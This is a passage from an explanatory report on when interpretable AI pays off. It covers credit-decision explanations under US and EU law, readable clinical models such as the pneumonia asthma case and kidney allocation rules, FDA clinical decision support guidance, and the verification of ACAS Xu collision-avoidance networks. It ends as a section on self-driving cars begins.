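A lender that doesn't want the constraint can train the most accurate model it can and explain the refusals afterwards. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, tested this approach with academics from Stanford University by applying open-source tools and tools from seven companies to a common set of lending models. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind a model's refusals, but quality varied and no tool was best at every task. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model before relying on it.

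Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP explanations reproduce about 80% of the variation in a model's outputs. That can be accurate enough for a legal notice that only has to name the principal reasons, because a tool can miss a fifth of the variation in scores and still rank the right factors highest. The risk is greatest when several factors matter about equally, because a small error can then change which ones are listed.

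Much of the cost of this approach is fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque model reduces losses by 0.1% of the amount lent, and that testing the explanations and having lawyers review them costs $500,000 a year. A lender with $2 billion in loans saves $2 million and comes out $1.5 million ahead. A lender with $200 million saves only $200,000 and would do better with a scorecard. The April guidance makes opaque models slightly more attractive to smaller banks, which are now generally outside its scope and may spend less on validation.

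### Europe's right to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

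The court ruled on February 27, 2025 that the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step would be enough. A readable formula therefore doesn't satisfy the duty if the customer can't follow it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result, which is roughly what the swaps in the table show.

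The ruling also limits how much secrecy a company loses. If the company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A credit bureau can no longer cite trade secrets to refuse outright, but it doesn't have to give its formula to everyone who asks.

SmarterArticles describes several 2026 papers that cast doubt on how much such explanations help. In one, three researchers in Germany show that the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. The methods describe how a model behaved, and a model can behave consistently and still be mistaken. Explanations are better at exposing wrong data. An applicant who has never missed a payment but sees "payment record" given as the reason for a refusal knows to look for an error in their credit file.

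SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, has gone further by designing a fully legible score, with 12 published criteria and points that consumers can add up themselves. This discloses more than the court's ruling required. Whether it pays depends mainly on lenders, who buy scores to predict defaults and would have a reason to use a different score if a simpler one was noticeably worse at predicting them.

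The EU's AI Act imposes further duties because it classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Under the original timetable, companies had to meet requirements on documentation, human oversight and transparency from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements until as late as December 2, 2027. A bureau that redesigns its score early may therefore pay for the work well before it brings any legal benefit under the AI Act.

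### When full transparency is inefficient

A regulator could go further and ban lenders from using any model too complex to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses economic theory to examine when that would be wise. In the paper's model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about loans that would go bad in a recession.

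The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, which may have hundreds of inputs. It sees only a simple explanation, a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few chosen inputs. It can dictate the weights in that regression, and the lender may then use any model that fits them. The lender's best response has two parts:

final score = simple part set by the regulator + remainder chosen by the lender

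It matters a great deal which inputs the explanation includes, because the regulator can control only how the lender uses those inputs. For example, having a home-equity line of credit, a loan secured on the value of a house, might be a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a recession. If the explanation covers the credit line, the regulator can make the lender treat it cautiously. An explanation that covers only past defaults lets the regulator control how much those defaults count, but the lender can still treat the credit line as it pleases.

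A ban on complex models gives the regulator complete control, but it also throws away everything that a simple formula can't express. Let f\* be the regulator's ideal scoring function and f_L the lender's. Let C(f) be the average squared error that remains after fitting the best simple formula to f. If both sides care about the same population of borrowers and the simple formula uses the same inputs under either policy, the ban is better only when

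C(f\*) < C(f\* − f_L)

A regulator considering a ban on complex models has to weigh the detail it would lose by insisting on a simple model against the disagreement with the lender that a simple explanation would fail to catch. If the regulator and the lender want nearly the same thing, that undetected disagreement is close to zero and a ban does more harm than good. A ban makes sense when the disagreement is large and hard to detect, or when a simple model would predict almost as well.

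Blattner and colleagues then tried the policies on US credit bureau data. They trained an opaque model, built from many decision trees, on more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 inputs. With no constraint, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Restricting the lender to a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing the complex model but regulating it through a general-purpose explanation, based on the inputs that best summarised its scores, cut the gap to 0.9 points. An explanation based on the inputs most closely related to group differences cut the gap almost to zero, and the score still predicted well.

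This is good evidence against assuming that a readable model must be a fairer one. But the result depends on a regulator that knows what it is worried about and has the power to demand the right explanation. The main theoretical results also assume that the regulator knows the statistical patterns in the data as well as the lender does. A real lender may have years of private records on its customers, which would make a harmful remainder harder for the regulator to spot.

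The regulator in that experiment cared about disparate impact, which Regulation B no longer mentions. Unless a regulator asks for the targeted explanation, a US lender has less reason to abandon the unconstrained model and its 4.5-point gap. The study's explanations also went to the regulator and described the model's average behaviour. The study therefore supports letting lenders use complex models under supervision, but has little bearing on whether a refused applicant should receive reasons.

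### When a mandate can leave customers worse off

Mohammadi and colleagues model two firms that sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan, and compete on price, quality and the explanations they give customers. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. A policymaker sets the level of detail, then either requires both firms to provide explanations at that level or lets each firm decide whether to.

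They find that mandatory explanations often make society better off. But requiring full explanations can leave both firms and customers worse off than requiring partial ones, and a voluntary system sometimes does as well as a mandatory one. This is because firms that offer different explanations can appeal to different customers and avoid price wars, and a uniform rule stops them from doing so. Customers may also pay for explanations indirectly, since firms can charge more for a product that customers value more.

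The model favours mandates by assuming that explanation tools are free, that rivals never copy a firm's product, and that customers never use an explanation to game the system. Dropping these assumptions would generally make a full mandate look worse. (Mohammadi and colleagues left out attacks partly because they knew of no documented case in which explanations had enabled one.) The possible harm to customers therefore comes from how the two firms compete, and a market with many lenders might behave differently.

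The most important assumption for lending is that customers see what each firm offers and choose between them. This fits a borrower comparing two approved offers fairly well. But an adverse action notice goes to someone the lender has already turned away, who probably didn't consider how well the lender explains refusals when deciding where to apply. The lender earns nothing from that person, so it has little commercial reason to explain its decision well. Voluntary explanations are therefore least likely to be enough for applicants who are refused.

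## Clinical software whose reasoning a doctor can check

A doctor who sees why a program recommends a treatment can overrule the recommendation before the patient is treated, whereas a refused borrower can use a lender's reasons only to correct a mistake or apply again. Hospitals therefore have a practical use for interpretability, and since 2016 US law has given software makers a regulatory reason to offer it.

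### The model that treated asthma as good news

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a US project to reduce health costs trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, they had an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, of 0.86. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, had an AUC of 0.77.

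The team chose logistic regression anyway, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that kept their death rate low.

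The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but it rejected the networks because it couldn't find out what else was wrong with them. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive care, a network might treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

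Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that also includes some pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, b is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one input and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. With 46 inputs and ten pairs, the whole model fits on 56 plots. The asthma plot has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for patients without it. The first is below zero, so asthma lowers the predicted risk.

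An expert can delete that plot or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that everything else about a patient adds up to −2.0, a 12% risk of death. An asthma value of −0.3 lowers the risk to 9%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 15%. Every plot averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall.

The plots also exposed problems the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

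The researchers compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. US hospitals with unusually high return rates pay penalties.

| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
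| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison doesn't include the 1990s neural network, but that network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model with pairs. So by 2015 a hospital could have had about the same accuracy as the neural network from a model it could read.

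AUC is a poor guide to the value of the repair, though. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model scores better if it treats asthma as protective. Fixing the fault probably lowers AUC while making the model safer, so a company that picks its models by AUC alone would keep the fault.

Neural networks have also become easier to inspect since the 1990s. A team could now run SHAP on the network and would probably see asthma lowering the risk, at little cost. The additive model still has an advantage because its 56 plots are the model itself, so a reviewer who has checked them all has seen the whole model. That advantage shrinks as models grow. The hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, far too many for a person to inspect, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients.

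### Readable rules for donated kidneys

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were never transplanted. Many were probably usable at first but deteriorated while staff offered them to one patient after another in the order set by national rules. Staff can break the order and offer a kidney to someone likely to accept it quickly, but this is unfair to the people they skip.

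Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tested whether readable rules could identify the kidneys worth moving out of the queue. They trained models on donor records to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, then tested them on 21,574 kidneys left out of the training data.

"Cost" in this study is a weighted count of mistakes and has nothing to do with money. Leaving a kidney in the queue when nobody accepts it within 100 offers costs 1. Moving a kidney out of the queue when someone would have accepted it costs 0.5. If p is the chance of acceptance within 100 offers, the expected cost is 1 − p for leaving the kidney in the queue and 0.5p for moving it. Leaving it there is cheaper when

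1 − p < 0.5p, or p > 2/3

The researchers used two readable models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. For each rule, they calculated a 99% confidence interval for p from a separate batch of kidneys. A rule gives a recommendation only if its whole interval is above or below two-thirds. For kidneys with a very poor quality score, scarring and damaged blood vessels, the tree's interval is 3% to 7%, so those kidneys leave the queue. For one group of better kidneys with some scarring, the interval is 49% to 71%, so the tree makes no recommendation.

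If both models reach the same decision, or only one reaches a decision, the system follows it. Otherwise it refers the kidney for individual review. Together the readable rules settled 93.5% of cases. XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees, decided the remaining cases because the study had no human reviewers. The baseline used XGBoost for every case.

| Which readable models reached a decision | Share of kidneys | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, readable system |
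|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Decision tree only | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Rule set only | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 (XGBoost decides) |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

Overall, the readable system's weighted error was 9.1% higher, or about 12 extra units per thousand kidneys. That is equivalent to leaving 12 more hard-to-place kidneys in the queue or unnecessarily moving 24 more out of it. About two-thirds of the increase came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one readable model produced a decision. These were mostly of middling quality and were also difficult for XGBoost.

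If the system also referred those kidneys for review, the extra cost would fall to 3.1%, but reviewers would have to look at 20.6% of kidneys instead of 6.5%. If they did as well as XGBoost, avoiding each unit of cost would take about 18 more reviews. Real reviewers might do better or worse, which would change both percentages.

The simplest alternative is the quality score that transplant staff already use. On its own, with a well-chosen cutoff, it had an average cost of 0.180, so the readable system achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that XGBoost offered over current tools. The remaining quarter still matters, because of 2,738 reasonably good kidneys in the test data that hospitals had discarded, the readable system would have moved 1,920 out of the queue and XGBoost 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the additional 159 would have reached a patient.

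In return, experts have only 113 rules to check, instead of thousands of separate decisions. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent try this by comparing each rule with medical research. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight moved kidneys with signs of acute injury out of the queue. Transplant centres have often turned such kidneys down, but recent studies suggest that many work well once transplanted. As with asthma, the models had learned what doctors did, which isn't always what they should have done. Doctors have yet to confirm the agent's findings.

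### When software is not a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, exempts some software meant for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as lab results and treatment guidelines. It must support a professional's decision, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

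Only the last condition rewards interpretability. FDA recommends that the maker meet it by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it relies on, and reporting how well the algorithm did in clinical studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient mattered and flag any that were missing.

Two of FDA's examples show how little can separate an exempt product from a regulated one. Both search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient. The exempt one ranks cancer drugs, gives the doctor the full study reports and points out the studies that best match the patient. The other ranks treatments for depression and does neither, so FDA considers it a device. Its maker could probably make it exempt by adding both features, without changing the ranking algorithm.

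The condition therefore doesn't require software to be interpretable by design. FDA applies it "regardless of the complexity of the software", including to proprietary products. At a March town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a large language model could qualify if it gave the professional enough information to review the recommendation. A company with an opaque model can try to meet the condition with good documentation and an after-the-fact explanation.

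### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

In its 2019 draft guidance, FDA interpreted the exemption fairly generously. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the final version of September 2022 was much narrower, and some types of software that had seemed exempt no longer were. Under the new restrictions listed in Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), exempt software could not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, support urgent decisions or replace the professional's judgement.

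FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. A product that gives a single recommendation still formally fails the conditions, but FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. At the town hall, the official confirmed that this policy can cover a single risk score. FDA also moved the restriction on urgent decisions into the condition about independent review, because a professional in a hurry has no time for such a review.

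Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation. It is still an improvement for makers of risk scores, but it is less secure than an exemption written into law because FDA could change its enforcement policy without asking Congress.

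The pneumonia model would be a borderline case today. It produces one risk score from lab results, a physical examination and findings that a doctor has already read from an X-ray, all of which FDA might accept. But doctors often decide within hours whether to admit a pneumonia patient. FDA treats software as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, or raises an alarm about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If FDA considered the admission decision equally urgent, it would regulate even a perfectly readable model as a device.

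### What the exemption is worth

Companies usually bring a regulated device to market through a 510(k) submission, in which they show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The fee was $26,067 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Posts Next Year's Medical Device Fee Schedule*. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that application fees rose by 10% the following year, which would make it about $28,700. Most companies also pay $13,785 a year to register, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. A company's first device therefore costs around $42,000 in fees. If no similar product exists, the company may instead need a De Novo review, which costs $191,020, or $47,755 for a small business.

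The delay can easily cost more than the fees. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. If the process takes five months and the product would have brought in $100,000 a month, the company loses $500,000 in sales, about 12 times the fees. It also has to pay people to prepare the submission and to maintain the quality controls that device makers need.

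An exempt company avoids the wait for FDA clearance and some of the work, but it still needs clinical evidence to show the professionals who use its software. It also can't advertise FDA clearance, which some hospitals may find reassuring. The exemption is worth most to a small company with one product that works from patient records and supports decisions that aren't urgent. A large device maker saves much less because it already has the staff and quality controls for clearance.

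### Opaque imaging products

Opaque products have not struggled to reach the market, which suggests that doctors and regulators don't insist on understanding how a product works. By mid-2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, roughly three-quarters of them in radiology. Many of these products use neural networks that nobody can interpret, and their makers won permission to sell them mainly by showing how well they perform.

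Software that analyses a medical image is a device even if a doctor can check its reasoning, so these companies could not have avoided review by paying for an interpretable design. The list also omits exempt products, which never go through clearance, so it doesn't show how many companies made their software interpretable to qualify for the exemption.

Radiologists also need an explanation less than most users do. If a program marks a possible tumour on a scan, the radiologist can look at that spot and judge it without knowing how the network found it. A doctor told that a patient is predicted to die within a month has nothing similar to look at. Interpretability is therefore more likely to pay for itself in software that predicts risks from records than in software that finds abnormalities in medical images.

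### Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

The exemption assumes that a professional who can review a recommendation will catch a bad one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a version of that assumption in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions, while others saw the predictions along with heat maps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

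Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps were added. The researchers also tested models they had deliberately biased, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't take this as a warning.

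The trial used written cases and one kind of after-the-fact explanation, and a list of reasons in plain words might work better than a heat map. But researchers found the asthma fault by reading the model's rules before any hospital used them, when they had time to ask why a rule looked wrong. A clinician with one patient and one heat map has a much harder job. A hospital would probably gain more by paying a few experts to check a readable model before buying it than by giving every doctor an explanation with every prediction.

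## Certifying neural networks for aircraft

A pilot who gets a collision warning has only seconds to act, too little time to check the software's advice as a doctor usually could. Aviation regulators therefore want evidence that the software works before anyone flies with it. In collision avoidance, researchers have mostly tried to prove what a neural network will do without explaining how it does it, so the need for evidence may not make aircraft makers good customers for interpretable AI.

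### What conventional flight software has to show

Developers of airborne software normally follow the standard DO-178C. It sets five levels of rigour, from Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, for software that has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all code back to a requirement. They must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement.

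Developers also have to show that their tests exercise the code's logic. For example, the code might contain the rule "if the other aircraft is near and closing, warn the pilot". Level C tests must run every statement, so one test with a near, closing aircraft is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays off. Level A tests must show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes three tests: near and closing, near but not closing, and closing but not near.

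A neural network can pass such tests without anyone learning much about it. The program that runs it is short, since it mostly multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces negative sums with zero, so a few tests would run every line. But the network's behaviour depends on thousands of weights set by training, and no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight implements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the failure of existing standards to this shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

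Neural networks can still pass the conventional certification process when a failure would be less serious. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that this has been shown up to Level C for a few applications, including a program that reads runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient above Level C.

### A table too large for the aircraft

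Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Its planned successor is ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. The designers of ACAS X modelled how an encounter between two aircraft could develop after each possible manoeuvre, and computed a score for every manoeuvre in every situation. These scores form a very large lookup table.

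For horizontal manoeuvres, the ACAS Xu table describes an encounter using seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both aircraft's speeds. These quantities form a grid of 120 million points. Each point has a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), so the table holds 600 million numbers. In flight, the computer finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score.

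Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the original table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing points where the scores changed smoothly cut it to just over 2 GB, which was still too much for certified aircraft computers. Modern hardware could hold it easily, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is expensive and slow. Certification therefore began to shape the product before any regulator was asked to approve a network, as the researchers looked for a version under 120 MB that would run on existing computers.

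The first attempt used decision trees, which are readable when they are small. Trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table's advisory at more than 6% of grid points, and a tree that size is too large to read. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB.

The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error by the network can change which one ranks first. During training, the researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. This increased the network's agreement with the table on turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because it smoothed out jumps between neighbouring grid points.

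An earlier ACAS Xa table, which covered only vertical manoeuvres, did not need a neural network because ordinary compression that exploited repeated scores was enough. For drones, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes using a graph of yes-or-no questions that shares identical branches instead of a network. Such a graph can reproduce a table exactly, so if it is small and fast enough, a developer could avoid having to certify a network.

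### Proving what a network will do

Engineers had tested ACAS X in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also accepts inputs between the tested ones, and simulations can't rule out a dangerous advisory there. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a solver that can (*Reluplex*, 2017). They applied it to a later version of the drone system, which had replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to speed up the calculation. Together they take up less than 3 MB.

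Each network contains 300 units that compute max(0, x), so a unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once the solver knows which units are on, the rest of the network is ordinary linear arithmetic. Here is an invented network with two units, which calculates a warning score from the distance d to another aircraft in miles:

score = max(0, 3 − d) − max(0, 1 − d)

Suppose engineers want to prove that the score is at least 1 whenever d is between 0 and 2. The solver searches for a counterexample, a distance in that range with a score below 1. The first unit is always on in this range, so only the second can switch on or off. If d is below 1, both units are on and the score is (3 − d) − (1 − d) = 2. If d is between 1 and 2, the second unit outputs zero and the score is 3 − d, which is at least 1. There is no counterexample, so the property holds throughout the range.

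A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states to check, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing units to break the max rule, then repairing the violations. It considers the on and off cases separately only for units that keep needing repair. Doing this for about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens. Six held on every network tested. These are some of the results:

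| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved on all 42 networks tested | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | Proved on the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a set threshold | Proved on 41 networks, no answer on four | 110 hours for the 41 |
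| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved on one network, false on 35 | 23 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer on the one network tested | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False on the one network tested | 11 hours |

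Checking the ten properties took about 244 hours of computing, excluding the runs that timed out. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost $244, which is trivial for an aircraft programme. Paying experts to choose the properties and decide what to do when one fails probably costs more.

The last property in the table was false because of a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the original lookup table. The researchers planned to retrain it. On 35 networks, "clear of conflict" was the worst option, but the researchers judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away.

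Reluplex's proofs could also be wrong because it uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that every result was correct.

### Checking every entry instead

Solvers do not yet scale well enough to prove everything an aircraft maker might want to prove. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, which limits it in practice to small regions of the input space. They also cite a 2023 comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, in which none was both complete and scalable. Researchers are still extending Reluplex to other network designs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, applies it to convolutional networks, which often process images.

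Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center use a simpler method called a Safety Net. They run the network on every grid point in the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the computer checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point.

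The method was tested on simplified, open-source versions of the two systems. The horizontal version has about 2.2 million grid points, and its networks were right on 99.65% of them. The networks and their exceptions together take up 4.8 MiB (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte). The vertical version has about 36 million points, and its networks were right on 97.77% of them. The remaining 800,000 or so exceptions take up nearly all of its 223 MiB. A recent flight computer has 512 MB of memory, so both versions would fit.

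The researchers estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the vertical version to about 20 MiB. They kept the larger format because it is easier to audit. It takes up about 200 MiB more, which fits on a computer with 512 MB but would not fit on one with 120 MB.

A full ACAS Xu would be much harder to fit because it would have around 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, compared with about 54,000 in the simplified horizontal version. The check also covers only the grid points, so it guarantees nothing about situations between them unless the system rounds its inputs to the nearest point. An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, covered whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

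### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what evidence should replace the link from requirements to code. Its main answer is "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training process and the finished model. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, calls for evidence that the model meets its requirements and behaves stably across the full range of conditions it is designed for. (These levels describe how much the AI does, and are separate from the safety levels in DO-178C. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it can make decisions under human oversight.)

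The guidance separates explanations for pilots from those for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Engineers and certifiers need to find hidden biases and rule out unintended behaviour. The developer must identify who needs an explanation and document the methods that will provide it. EASA accepts explanations of the whole model or of single outputs, and its examples include saliency maps, which are heat maps like those the clinicians saw on X-rays. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inside of a neural network transparent enough.

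Other objectives concern the system's behaviour in use. The system should give a confidence level for its outputs and detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. Developers must also provide a way to record inputs and outputs, so that investigators can reconstruct the sequence that preceded an accident. An opaque network can meet the recording requirement, because the record doesn't have to show why the network produced an output.

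Pilots need something simpler that they can use during a flight. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. A long explanation would be useless with a collision seconds away, but it might help a crew choose an airport to divert to. Kairós Aeroespacial is developing a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainties in this second kind of decision. As Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the company says crews can trace the software's reasoning. The product was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions in an EASA competition, but that does not show that it is certified or has customers.

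EASA has not yet turned this guidance into finished rules. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA's plan for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on the 2024 guidance. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to Ryan, EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may run with no human present.

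Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The committee, formed in 2019, published an analysis in 2021 of why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) listed a target publication date of June 2026, but in August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. EUROCAE has scheduled some supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, for June 2027.

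### What certification rewards

Developers pay for certification because they can't sell a product for use on aircraft without it. For collision avoidance, neither a solver's proof nor a Safety Net requires anyone to understand the network. Christensen and colleagues say that a Safety Net meets several of EASA's verification objectives whichever network it contains. Even their worst network would qualify, because the list of exceptions corrects all its errors, and a better network only shortens the list. Paying for a more interpretable network would therefore gain a developer nothing on those objectives.

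The developer gains much more from keeping the task narrow and the network small. Collision avoidance has only seven inputs, and the lookup table already gives the right answer at every grid point. The developer can therefore check the network against all of those answers and, if the network is small, also prove some properties between the points.

People still have to understand the task well enough to specify the right properties. A solver could have checked the pneumonia networks for the asthma fault, but only if someone had already suspected it. A proof about a collision-avoidance network also doesn't show that following its advice prevents collisions, because that depends on how the aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work.

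For now, the rules favour legible design indirectly. A company that can write a function as ordinary code has an established route to approval, even at Levels A and B, but if it uses a neural network instead, it has to help work out what counts as evidence. That work could easily cost more than any improvement in performance is worth. The advantage of ordinary code should shrink once EASA and the standards committee finish their work.

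Interpretability may be worth more for tasks that have no complete reference, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Nobody can list the right answer for every possible image, and a runway is very hard to define in terms of pixels, so there are few properties for a solver to prove. The developer must rely more on test data and on methods such as saliency maps. Similar heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the X-ray trial, although an engineer with months to study a network might learn more from them. EASA describes its list of methods as illustrative and expects better ones to emerge from research.

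## Separate modules or one network in self-driving cars

Driving has no complete list of right answers to check a network against. Companies have nonetheless put both interpretable and opaque designs on public roads, and most have since moved towards a mixture of the two. Much of what they publish about the choice promotes their own products.

### One missed cyclist in two designs

In a modular system, engineers divide driving into stages and decide what data passes between them. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will go next, and planning chooses a path and a speed. People can read the data at every step. One entry in the object list might describe a cyclist 22 metres ahead, 1.5 metres to the right of the car's path and moving at 4 metres per second.

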